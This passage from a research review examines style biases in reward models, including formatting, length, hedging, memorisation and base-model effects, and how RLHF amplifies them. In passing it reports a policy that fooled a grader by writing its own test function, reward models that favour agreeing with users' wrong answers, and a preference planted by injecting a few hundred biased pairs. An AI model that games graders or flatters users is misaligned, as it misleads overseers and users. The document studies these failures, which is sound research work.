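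For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated each answer separately for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the average decided which answer won. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is why the format differences in UltraFeedback are weaker. Bold was only 1.2 times as common in chosen answers as in rejected ones, and exclamation marks and affirmative openings were slightly less common in chosen answers. But the imbalance for lists was as large as in AlpacaEval, and the imbalance for links was larger. UltraFeedback also used different prompts and models to produce the answers, so the separate ratings may not be the reason for the weaker differences. Separate ratings seem a sensible precaution, but they didn't remove the advantage of lists.

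### From labels to one reward model

The fourth collection, RLHFlow-Preference, combines about 700,000 pairs from many sources. It is the most useful of the four for tracing a preference because FsfairX, one of the reward models in the deletion test, was trained on it.

| Feature | Chosen answers with it | Rejected answers with it | FsfairX prefers the version with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 2.40% | 1.74% | 96% |
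| List | 14.99% | 10.77% | 69% |
| Link | 2.15% | 1.89% | 65% |
| Affirmative opening | 5.58% | 5.19% | 60% |
| Exclamation mark | 15.41% | 15.93% | 29% |
| Emoji | 0.49% | 0.61% | 15% |

FsfairX favours all four features that were more common in chosen answers and penalises both that were more common in rejected ones. If the directions were unrelated, the chance of all six matching would be 1 in 64. The strength of its preferences matches the data less closely. Bold and lists had almost the same ratio of chosen to rejected, but its preference is far more consistent for bold than for lists.

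Zephyr, which learned from UltraFeedback, has preferences that match its training data less closely. Zhang and colleagues describe its 72% preference for exclamation marks as consistent with UltraFeedback, but by their own counts exclamation marks were less common in the chosen answers. Zephyr also preferred the plain version to the bold one, although the labels slightly favored bold. By contrast, a reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback pairs with a clear gap in ratings preferred bold in 89% of pairs and lists in 92.5%. The labels are therefore only part of the explanation. The two models also differed in training method and base model.

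### How a slight imbalance becomes a consistent preference

Bharadwaj and colleagues counted how often a feature won when only one answer in a pair had it, which the percentages above don't show. They took 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, the training data of the four reward models they studied, and used GPT-4o to identify which answers were lists and which contained jargon. When only one answer was a list, it was the preferred answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

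Under the Bradley–Terry model, a win rate of 65.5% corresponds to a gap of 0.64 points. Suppose a reward model learns this preference exactly and adds 0.64 points to every structured answer. The two versions in a counterfactual pair differ only in structure, so the structured one always scores higher and the skew rate is 100%. A gap of 0.64 still predicts that about a third of people would choose the plain version, so the learned gap isn't an overstatement of the preference. The skew rate is high because the scores are fixed, while people's choices vary.

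A skew rate of 89.5% for structure therefore does not prove that training amplified the preference in the labels. The size of the gap is better evidence. By that measure, the DeBERTa reward model seems to have amplified a preference in its labels, since its penalty for hedging was far larger than the labels' slight tendency against it.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested for amplification by correlating the difference in a feature between two answers with the choice between them. On their controlled pairs, the average correlation over five features was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. If the two versions always differed by the same amount and appeared in random order, people would have chosen the version with more of the feature about 44% of the time, and the reward model about 68%. People slightly disfavoured the features on average while the model favoured them, so the paper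 understates the difference when it describes the features as nearly three times as predictive of the model's choices as of people's.

The averages combine several different situations:

- **Structure:** the reward models' preference was more consistent than the training labels, but readers of the controlled pairs preferred structure about as often as the models did.
- **Jargon:** the reward models chose the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs and readers in only 20.9%. The models were close to the 54.4% in their training labels, so they seem to have reproduced the labels and missed a dislike that the labels didn't record.
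- **Length:** the reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs and readers in 33.7%. The labels in the training sample had about the same correlation with length as the readers' choices did, so copying the labels would not have produced this preference.

Length is the strongest case for amplification in the study, although the longer versions also contained extra details.

### Features that occur together

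Answers with jargon can often be preferred in the training labels but lose in controlled pairs, because ordinary answers that use technical terms often also contain more expert detail. The controlled pairs isolate the effect of jargon by rewriting an answer to add technical terms without adding detail.

An invented example shows how a reward model can acquire a preference that no labeller had. Take 100 pairs in which only one answer is a list. The list is the more thorough answer in 75 of them. People choose the more thorough answer 80% of the time and don't care about layout. The list then wins

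$$75 \times 0.8 + 25 \times 0.2 = 65$$

of the 100 pairs, almost the same rate as in the Skywork data.

A reward model that always recognised the more thorough answer would predict these choices best by adding 1.39 points for thoroughness and nothing for the list. One that could detect lists but not thoroughness would do best by adding 0.62 points for the list. Real reward models are somewhere in between. If a model identified the more thorough answer only 70% of the time, its best bonus for the list on these pairs would still be 0.56 points, because the list would be evidence of thoroughness that the model had otherwise missed. If two answers then differed only in whether they used a list, people would split evenly, but the reward model would choose the list every time.

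More labels of the same kind would not remove this bonus, because it helps the reward model predict those labels. *DynaCF* (2026) calls such behaviour shortcut learning, meaning reliance on cues that predict the training labels but do not match the intended task. Its examples include length, formatting, confidence markers and template-like phrases.

Sometimes the data can't separate two features. If every list in the training data were also the longer answer, a bonus of 0.6 points for lists, the same bonus for length, or 0.3 points for each would all make identical predictions. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) calls the result reward confusion. The rule a reward model learns then depends on something other than the labels, such as what its base model already represents well.

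### Adding a few hundred biased pairs

Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment with controlled bias in the data. They started from 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs and deleted every example with the format they were studying. They then added a small number of pairs whose answers differed only in that format, with the formatted answer always the winner. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct as a reward model on this mixture and measured its preferences with 200 deletion pairs per format.

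| Biased pairs added | Prefers bold, after adding bold pairs | Prefers list, after adding list pairs |
|---|---|---|
| none | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

An addition of 0.70% is about 500 pairs at most. For lists, a fifth of that number produced most of the effect.

So few pairs can have a large effect because both answers in each pair have the same content, so the reward model can reduce its loss on them only by scoring the format higher. The filtering also removed any pairs in which a formatted answer was rejected, so nothing in the rest of the data counteracted this change. An ordinary dataset has formatted answers among both the chosen and the rejected responses, so 500 biased pairs would probably have less effect there. The effect may also have been larger because the same deletion process produced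 both the test pairs and the added pairs. The experiment shows how easily a reward model can learn a format preference, but it doesn't show that a few bad labels caused the preferences in published models.

After removing every example with bold text, Zhang and colleagues still found a 57.5% preference for bold (first row), which they regard as a significant bias. With 200 test pairs, however, that figure is only just outside the range of chance. In a related experiment that removed both formats, the preference for bold was 49%. If a small preference did remain, it must have come from the base model or from features that resemble bold, since the labeled data no longer contained any bold text.

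### What seven preference datasets reward

Counts like these require a researcher to choose the features in advance. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, used a sparse autoencoder to find them instead. The method has three steps:

1. A text-embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, and the autoencoder breaks the difference between the two answers in a pair into a few features out of a possible 32.
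2. GPT-5 reads pairs with high values of a feature and describes what distinguishes the answers. A smaller model checks the description on other pairs.
3. A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning when the difference in length is held fixed.

They applied this to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. Responses with structured formatting tended to win across the datasets. In Arena votes, Markdown formatting raised the win rate by 19 percentage points. In Community Alignment, where people choose among four answers from the same language model, writing in prose instead of a list lowered the win rate by 48 points.

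The Arena figure is much larger than the weights LMSYS found for formatting after adjusting for length. Movva and colleagues used newer votes, left out maths and coding, and treated headings, lists and bold as one feature, any of which could account for part of the difference. Neither regression includes a measure of answer quality, so some of the 19 points may be due to better content. In Community Alignment, though, at least some of the preference is for the layout itself, because some people explained their choices and one wrote that the list format made a cycling route easier to read and understand.

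The effect of tone varied between datasets. Arena voters favoured an informal, expressive style with jokes, exclamation marks and emojis, but raters in the PRISM dataset, who came from 38 countries, strongly disfavoured it. Jokes also did well on Reddit but badly in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of judgements on helpfulness and harmlessness. Developers often mix such datasets. The data for FsfairX included HH-RLHF and a collection of Reddit comments, so its near-even split on exclamation marks could result from opposite preferences cancelling out.

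The datasets were more consistent on uncertainty. Answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question won 14 points less often in HH-RLHF and 10 points less often in PRISM, and cautious, noncommittal answers won 21 points less often in Arena. Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model trained on HH-RLHF may learn to avoid all uncertainty, even though the raters only wanted a helpful answer where one was possible. That would produce the penalty on hedged wrong answers that Fein and colleagues measured. But PRISM's raters also marked down answers that asserted definite opinions, so they weren't simply rewarding confidence.

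Annotators within a dataset also disagree. The choice between prose and lists was by far the most divisive feature in Community Alignment, where an estimated 18% of annotators preferred prose. A standard reward model gives each answer one score for everybody, so if it is trained on the pooled labels, it will favour lists even for that 18%.

A dataset can also record preferences only about features that differ between the paired answers. If both answers to every prompt have the same layout, the labels contain no information about which layout people prefer. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differ a lot in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's answers came from one model instructed to express diverse values, and they differ more in topic.

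### Recognising who wrote the answer

When several language models write the answers, their styles can reveal which model wrote which. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, tested how much reward models rely on this. They trained small Llama reward models on 25 overlapping portions of each dataset, so that every pair was in 20 portions and missing from five. If $p$ is the probability that a reward model assigns to the human's choice, their measure is

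$$\text{memorisation} = \mathbb{E}[p \mid \text{pair in training data}] - \mathbb{E}[p \mid \text{pair held out}].$$

A pair that averages 0.9 when it is in the training data and 0.4 when it is not has a memorisation score of 0.5, and the reward model gets it right only because it was trained on that pair.

In PRISM, the identity of the language model that wrote each answer was one of the strongest predictors of memorisation. The reward models never saw which model wrote an answer, but they strongly favoured answers from particular models, mostly ones that people also liked. They did much worse on unseen pairs in which people had rejected an answer from a usually popular model. They did only moderately worse on such pairs in the training data, apparently because they had memorised these exceptions.

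A popular model's answers are often better, so favouring them is reasonable. But a reward model that does this can also learn to score that model's habits highly, including ones that contribute nothing. If the most popular model in a dataset often ends with "Hope this helps!", the reward model can learn to treat the phrase as a sign of a good answer. This could explain some of the preferences for stock phrases, though Verhoeven and colleagues did not test individual phrases.

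In Community Alignment, where one language model wrote everything, a strong predictor of memorisation was whether the labeller came from a second wave of recruitment aimed at people with less formal education. Verhoeven and colleagues interpret this as the reward models memorising a trait of those users. That seems doubtful, because whenever some people from this wave were held out, others remained in the training data. A reward model that had learned a rule about the group should have done well on the held-out people, but the reward models did badly on them. More likely, these labellers' choices were hard to predict and the reward models memorised them pair by pair.

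The results for length fit the idea of a shortcut better. Differences in length and complexity affected the reward models' performance more on unseen pairs than on training pairs. In the most heavily memorised PRISM pairs, people had chosen a very brief answer, sometimes a single word. The reward models had apparently learned a general preference for longer answers and memorised the exceptions, which does not help them judge new questions whose best answer is short.

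Verhoeven and colleagues trained for three passes through the data, although performance on unseen pairs was best after one. A normally trained reward model would therefore probably memorise less. A version with three times as many parameters gave similar results on PRISM, but it was still far smaller than the leading reward models. The analysis is also correlational. Rewriting one model's answers in another's style, without changing their content, would show more directly how much the score depends on which model seems to have written them.

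## How much the preferences differ between model families

When researchers have compared reward models trained on the same data but built on different base models, most of the style biases they examined kept their direction but varied in strength. This variation suggests that the preferences don't come only from the comparison data. Changing the training recipe can reverse a bias, as happened with length. The base model's clearest influence is on which words a reward model favours.

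### One recipe, different base models

Three of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested come from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and share a training recipe. One starts from Llama 3.1 8B, and the others from Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B. A fourth, AllenAI-Llama-8B, also starts from Llama 3.1 8B but has a different recipe. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost when the correct answer was made wordier or given a hedge. The last row shows how often a model favored a user's wrong answer on questions it got right when the user offered no opinion.

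| Bias | Skywork-Llama-8B | Skywork-Qwen-8B | Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | AllenAI-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wordier correct answer (school maths) | −7.5 | −13.9 | −11.8 | −25.0 |
| Hedged correct answer | −27.1 | −23.1 | −30.6 | −22.6 |
| Sides with user's wrong answer | 31% | 24% | 43% | 58% |

All three biases have the same direction in every column. The two 8B Skywork models, which differ mainly in their base model, are 4 to 7 points apart. The two Llama models, which differ in training recipe, are much further apart on wordiness (17.5 points) and on siding with the user (27.5 points). On hedging and siding with the user, the two Qwen models differ more from each other than the larger one does from Skywork-Llama-8B. A gap between one Llama model and one Qwen model is therefore weak evidence of a difference between the families.

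Differences between model families can also change with the benchmark. When a prompt listed the possible answers in a sentence, Skywork-Llama-8B was 24 points more accurate on school maths if the correct answer came first rather than last, while the gap for Skywork-Qwen-8B was 7.5 points. On BigBench's reasoning tasks, the Llama model had no gap, while the Qwen model had a 9.5-point gap. The order of the options isn't a matter of style, but these results are a reason for caution about any family comparison that uses a single benchmark.

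Fein and colleagues did not test bold text, lists or emojis, so their comparison doesn't cover formatting. The deletion test by Zhang and colleagues is a partial substitute. In that test, the base model alone did not determine whether a reward model preferred emojis. FsfairX, ArmoRM and Pairwise-model all start from Llama 3 8B, but they preferred the version with emojis in 15%, 55% and 71% of pairs, respectively.

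### The reversal of length bias

In the wordiness test, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct attempted each school maths problem 100 times. Fein and colleagues took one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. They then had Llama expand the correct solution to an average of 477 words. Each reward model compared the short and long correct solutions with the same incorrect one.

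DeBERTa, the reward model from 2023, chose the correct solution 49.5% of the time when it was short and 83.7% of the time when it was long. It couldn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, so the 34-point gain came from length alone. The four newer models all chose the correct solution less often when it was long. AllenAI-Llama-8B fell from 81.2% to 56.2%, so in at least a quarter of cases it chose the correct solution when it was short and rejected it when it was long. Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to developers' curation of the training data.

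Some penalty for padding is reasonable, since the long solutions took nearly three times as many words to reach the same answer, but it becomes a fault when it outweighs correctness. Part of the drop may also come from errors in the added steps, because a small language model can make mistakes when it expands a solution.

The newer models do not penalise length in every setting. The next table gives the correlation between an answer's score and its length in three settings. The first setting pools answers to many different prompts from RewardBench 2. The other two compare 64 answers to the same prompt, all written by Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, and average the results over prompts.

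| Reward model | RewardBench 2, pooled | AlpacaEval, same prompt | School maths, same question |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.47 | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.30 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.37 | −0.06 | 0.03 |

The pooled correlations are all positive, but they are hard to interpret because scores for different prompts aren't on a common scale. A prompt that calls for a long answer may simply produce higher scores. Within a single prompt, the newer models show little preference for longer or shorter answers. On school maths, their correlations are close to zero, even though they gave the expanded solutions lower scores. They seem to penalise heavy padding but respond little to ordinary variation in length between attempts.

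Newer and larger reward models still make more errors when the wrong answer is longer and more heavily formatted. Shinoda and colleagues ran RM-Bench on three reward models with different bases: GRM (Gemma 2 2B), FsfairX (Llama 3 8B) and INF-ORM (Llama 3.1 70B). The models' accuracy was 87%, 88% and 93% when the correct answer had the more elaborate style, and 46%, 50% and 52% when the wrong answer had it. Each model lost about 40 points. The 70B model was the most accurate in both cases but no less sensitive to style.

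The same three models differ considerably on the original RewardBench. FsfairX's accuracy fell from 95% when the better response was longer to 78% when it was shorter, while the other two lost a point or less. All three judged the same pairs, so harder questions in one half can't fully explain why only FsfairX fell so far. FsfairX looks unusually biased towards length on RewardBench, but not on RM-Bench.

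### Scoring every possible one-word answer

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models without choosing features in advance. It used a method called exhaustive token search, in which each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The scores gave a complete ranking of the tokens, which included word fragments, emojis and pieces of computer code. Models built on Llama 3 had about 128,000 tokens to score, and those built on Gemma 2 had about 256,000.

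The comparison covered ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. Two of them, one on each base, came from the same developer. The Gemma version ranked variants of "love" highest, while the Llama version ranked "freedom" first. Their lowest-ranked tokens differed even more. They were mostly slurs and words for violence in the Gemma version, and mostly fragments of code in the Llama version.

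The researchers correlated the rankings from every pair of models, then tested how well a shared base model, a shared developer, a similar size or a similar position on the RewardBench leaderboard predicted those correlations. Sharing a base model accounts for about 27% of the variance ($R^2 = .27$) when it is the only predictor.

That figure probably overstates the base model's separate contribution. In a regression that also included leaderboard position, the coefficient for a shared base model was only 0.05, against 0.69 for leaderboard position, and the two together explained 80% of the variance. The two predictors overlap so heavily in this sample of ten models that no regression can cleanly separate the base model's influence from that of general ability. The three large Gemma models ranked 2nd, 3rd and 5th, all the Llama models ranked between 10th and 20th, and the small Gemma model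 ranked 31st.

Models in both families tended to score more frequent English words higher. The effect was significant in eight of the ten models for "greatest thing" and seven for "worst thing". Positive words are more frequent in English, which could explain the result for "greatest thing". After an adjustment for sentiment, the number of models with a significant effect fell to five for "greatest thing" but rose to eight for "worst thing". The preference for frequent words fits the idea of typicality bias, although single words are very different from full answers.

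### Llama and Gemma trained on identical data

A controlled experiment in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence about the base model. It focused on two groups of words from psychology: *agency* words, which concern individual achievement ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and *communion* words, which concern relationships ("love", "family", "friendship"). Across 27 ways of asking for the best thing in the world, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing.

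The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the underlying language models assigned to these words, both before and after instruction tuning. The researchers also trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference pairs and settings. The gap between the two models was widest at the start. With 77,000 pairs from Skywork's collection, it narrowed for about the first third of training and then stayed the same.

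In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 training pairs from another collection, the Llama and Gemma reward models became more alike as the number of pairs grew. Christian and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly 100,000 pairs to overcome the difference. But a Qwen reward model, which favoured communion words even more than the Gemma one did, still differed from the Llama model after 106,000 pairs. A published pair of Llama and Gemma reward models also still differed widely after more than 630,000 pairs. Their training included a term that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its word preferences too.

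These results concern values and vocabulary much more than formatting. The closest they come to formatting is a comparison of the chat models themselves. If Gemma gives a token probability $p$ and Llama gives it probability $q$, the token's score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p).$$

The score is positive for tokens that Llama is more likely to produce than Gemma, and negative for the reverse. The weight $\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$ keeps tokens that neither model is likely to produce from dominating the list. In the comparison of Llama 3.2 3B with Gemma 2 2B, "Freedom" scored highest, at 0.50. The double asterisk that opens bold text scored lowest of about 85,000 tokens, at −0.51, and "Love" was next lowest, at −0.39. The small Gemma model was therefore much more likely to put its one-word answer in bold. The asterisks scored almost zero for the 9B and 27B versions of Gemma, so this isn't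 a trait of the whole family.

Nobody seems to have tested whether this kind of habit carries over into a reward model's scores. Christian and colleagues suppose that preference training deals effectively with style and tone while inherited values persist, but they did not measure style. Training Llama, Gemma and Qwen reward models on the same pairs and then running a deletion test for bold text would settle the question.

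The Ties subset of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides a related measure of arbitrary preferences. Its questions, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have several equally good answers. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, with comparatively small differences among the correct answers. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from several base models on two collections of preference data. For each combination of base model and data, the table shows the Ties score of the reward model that did best on the benchmark as a whole.

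| Base model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 62.4 | 56.0 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.1 | 71.1 | 76.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 56.1 | 57.5 | 60.6 |

Qwen had by far the best score with both collections but the worst with the Skywork data alone. The base model matters a great deal here, but its effect depends so strongly on the data that none of the three is the fairest starting point regardless of the data used.

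### Preference for familiar prose

A reward model might also favour whole answers that resemble its base model's writing. Malik and colleagues tested this with 977 prompts, each answered by eight language models. They ranked the answers to each prompt by each reward model's scores, then averaged the ranks across prompts. Reward models with Tulu, Llama and Qwen bases each ranked answers from their own base model, or its close relatives, slightly higher than the other reward models did.

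Every reward model ranked the same answers, so a difference in quality between the language models can't explain this result. The preference also held when the researchers separated the reward models by training data, although those trained on Tulu's data, which includes Tulu's own answers, ranked Tulu's answers higher.

Style is only one possible reason that preferences differ between model families. A reward model built on Qwen may also share Qwen's factual errors and so fail to penalize them. Pretraining can't be the whole cause either, because reward models built on Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had different preferences, even though those two models come from the same pretrained Llama model and diverged only in later training.

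Fein and colleagues measured the preference for familiar prose in another way, using the probability that a language model assigns to an answer. For language model $m$, they calculated

$$s_m(y \mid x) = \frac{\log P_m(y \mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)}, \qquad \Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname*{median}_{p \neq m}\, s_p(y \mid x).$$

Each language model $m$ scores an answer by its log probability per byte of text, which allows comparison between models that tokenize text differently. $\Delta s_m$ is this score minus the median score from the other language models, so an answer does not score higher just because it is predictable to every model. If $m$ gives an answer −0.50 per byte and the others' median is −0.55, then $\Delta s_m$ is +0.05, and the answer is more typical of $m$ than of the rest. The *model-style sensitivity* of a reward model is the Spearman correlation between its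 scores and $\Delta s_m$.

They calculated this for ten language models on 4,800 answers to real users' requests. The table shows the results for seven of the models, and its last row gives the average size over all ten.

| Language model | Skywork-Llama-8B | AllenAI-Llama-8B | Skywork-Qwen-8B | Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
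| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.08 | −0.05 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.21 | 0.01 | −0.12 | −0.12 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.05 | −0.12 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | −0.04 | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.20 | −0.07 |
| Average size, all ten | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The average correlations are weak, from 0.08 to 0.12. Squaring them suggests that resemblance to one language model typically accounts for about 1% of the variation in how a reward model ranks answers. The largest single correlation, 0.37, corresponds to about 14%.

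The reward models show little sign in these figures of favouring their own base model's style. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B slightly penalised prose typical of Qwen3 0.6B, its own base. Skywork-Qwen-8B favoured the style of Qwen3 8B no more than the two Llama-based reward models did. All five reward models, including DeBERTa, gave higher scores to answers typical of Qwen2.5 7B.

Quality could account for some of that agreement. A capable language model may assign relatively higher probability to good answers than weaker models do, and reward models should score good answers higher. Qwen2.5 0.5B, a much smaller model from the same series, has negative correlations with all five reward models, which is easier to explain by ability than by a family style. But ability doesn't explain why DeBERTa favours prose typical of Llama 2 and the three Skywork models penalise it. That difference looks more like a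 result of the training data.

The match between a reward model and the policy can still matter. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, which began with an average score of 54.1 on nine tasks. Nine reward models from Tulu's lineage, trained on data that matched the prompts, raised the score to about 60. Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had higher benchmark scores than any of those nine but raised it to only 54.5–56.4. The same three did better than all nine Tulu reward models when used to choose the best of 16 answers. Fein and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to model style may be part of the reason. The results show the risk of replacing a biased reward model with one from another lineage, but they don't show any effect on style, because the tasks mostly tested skills such as maths and coding.

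### Which preferences hold across families

Nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight reward models, and much of it from short exchanges in English. Bharadwaj and colleagues, for instance, caution that their results for length, structure, jargon, vagueness and flattery cover only single questions in English. The table sorts the preferences by how they vary between the models tested. "Untested" means no published comparison covers several families.

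| Preference | Models compared | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| **General** | | |
| Against hedges | Llama, Qwen and DeBERTa bases | All five penalise them, to different degrees |
| For the longer or more formatted answer on RM-Bench | Gemma and Llama bases, 2B to 70B | All three lose about 40 points when the wrong answer has the more elaborate style |
| For bold text | Seven models from 2024, several with Llama bases | Six favour it |
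| For frequent words as one-word answers | Gemma and Llama bases | Most of the ten favour them |
| **Varies in sign** | | |
| For wordier correct maths answers | Llama, Qwen and DeBERTa bases | DeBERTa favours them and four newer models penalise them |
| For emojis and exclamation marks | Seven models from 2024 | Directions differ even among models with a Llama 3 8B base |
| For agency words over communion words | Llama, Gemma and Qwen bases | Llama leans towards agency, Gemma and Qwen towards communion |
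| For prose typical of Llama 2 | Llama, Qwen and DeBERTa bases | DeBERTa favours it and three Skywork models penalise it |
| **Untested** | | |
| Headers, tables and em dashes | None | No test isolates them |
| Triple spaces and "Hope this helps!" | Skywork-Llama-8B only | Strong in some types of request |
| Bold text and lists with identical training data | None | No test varies only the base model |

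## How training turns a small preference into a habit

If a reward model's scores imply that 60% of people prefer a list, training on those scores can produce an assistant that uses lists in more than 90% of its answers. Zhang and colleagues argue that formatting is especially prone to this because a policy can change its format much more easily than it can improve its content.

Suppose, for example, that training draws five answers to each prompt, and one answer in five uses a list. About 67% of prompts then produce both a list and a plain answer, so the reward model's preference between them affects training on most prompts. If only one answer in 500 contains a clearly better explanation, about 1% of prompts produce one. Adding a list is also much the same change for every question, whereas a better explanation of tides doesn't help with a question about tax.

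### The best policy under a drift penalty

Written out in full, the RLHF objective of reward minus a drift penalty is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, and the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting ones. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, credit earlier work with the formula for the best policy, which is also the one behind the effect of typicality bias:

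$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

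Suppose the starting model uses lists in 20% of its answers, and the reward model scores lists 0.4 points higher than otherwise equal plain answers. The initial odds of a list are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and training multiplies them by $e^{0.4/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $e^4 \approx 55$, so the odds rise to about 13.6 and the share of lists to 93%. With $\beta = 0.2$, the factor is only $e^2 \approx 7.4$, and the share rises to 65%.

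| β | Odds multiplied by | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 20% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 55 | 93% |
| 0.05 | 2,981 | 99.9% |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 0.4 means that 60% of people would choose the list. Even if a reward model learned this preference exactly, training at $\beta = 0.1$ would push the policy to use lists 93% of the time, because the objective favors high scores rather than a mix of formats that matches people's preferences.

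Lamparth and colleagues point out that multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by that constant. So if one reward model spreads its scores more widely than another, the two can produce different habits at the same $\beta$, even if they rank all answers identically.

A stronger penalty limits style habits, but it also limits useful learning. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a grader that the policy could fool by writing its own test function. Without a penalty, the policy cheated in 50% of its answers, while its real accuracy rose from 38% to 45%. A penalty with $\beta = 0.05$ stopped the cheating, but accuracy reached only 41%. Accuracy varied a good deal between runs, so the size of that loss is uncertain. Some developers now leave out the penalty, according to *Gradient Regularization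 Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which cites the recipes for GLM-4.5 and Olmo. Without the penalty, the best policy would give only the highest-scoring answers, and how far a habit grows depends on how long training runs.

### Which traits spread

The example assumed that lists and plain answers were equally good. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a rule for any trait that an answer either has or lacks. For a given prompt, let $p$ be the share of the starting model's answers that have the trait, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ among answers with and without it. The share under the best policy, $p^*$, satisfies

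$$p^* - p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}.$$

If $p$ is 0 or 1, nothing changes. Otherwise, the trait becomes more common exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. Because $e^{r/\beta}$ grows quickly with $r$, a few answers with very high scores can largely determine its average. Lists could therefore score lower than prose on average and still become more common if the highest-scoring answers were lists.

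The rule also applies to the answers a policy writes, which differ in more than one feature. If a policy's lists tend to be more thorough than its prose, training with a reward model that scores thoroughness and ignores layout will still make lists more common. A rise in lists after training therefore doesn't by itself show that the reward model had a style bias.

Averages over many prompts can also hide the effect. If lists gained 0.4 points on half of all prompts and lost 0.4 on the other half, the average preference would be zero. With the same starting share of 20% and $\beta = 0.1$, lists would rise to 93% on the first half and fall to 0.5% on the second, for an overall share of 47%. This change could be an improvement if the prompts where lists gained points were the ones where readers wanted lists. Skywork-Llama-8B's near-zero average for lists on mixed prompts therefore doesn't rule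 out a large effect on a policy.

Best-of-n sampling works in a similar way. Shapira and colleagues show that it weights each answer in proportion to $U^{n-1}$, where $U$ is the share of the policy's answers that score no higher than that answer. With $n = 8$, an answer at the 90th percentile gets about half the top answer's weight, and a median answer gets less than 1% of the top answer's weight.

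To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues used questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. Best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts. The experiment tested agreement rather than formatting, but the mathematics is the same for any trait.

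### Bold text and lists in Llama 3 8B

Zhang and colleagues examined how a reward model's preference for bold text and lists affects the policy trained with it. They used four reward models from their experiment with injected training data. One was trained on data without either format, and the other three were trained to prefer bold text, lists or both.

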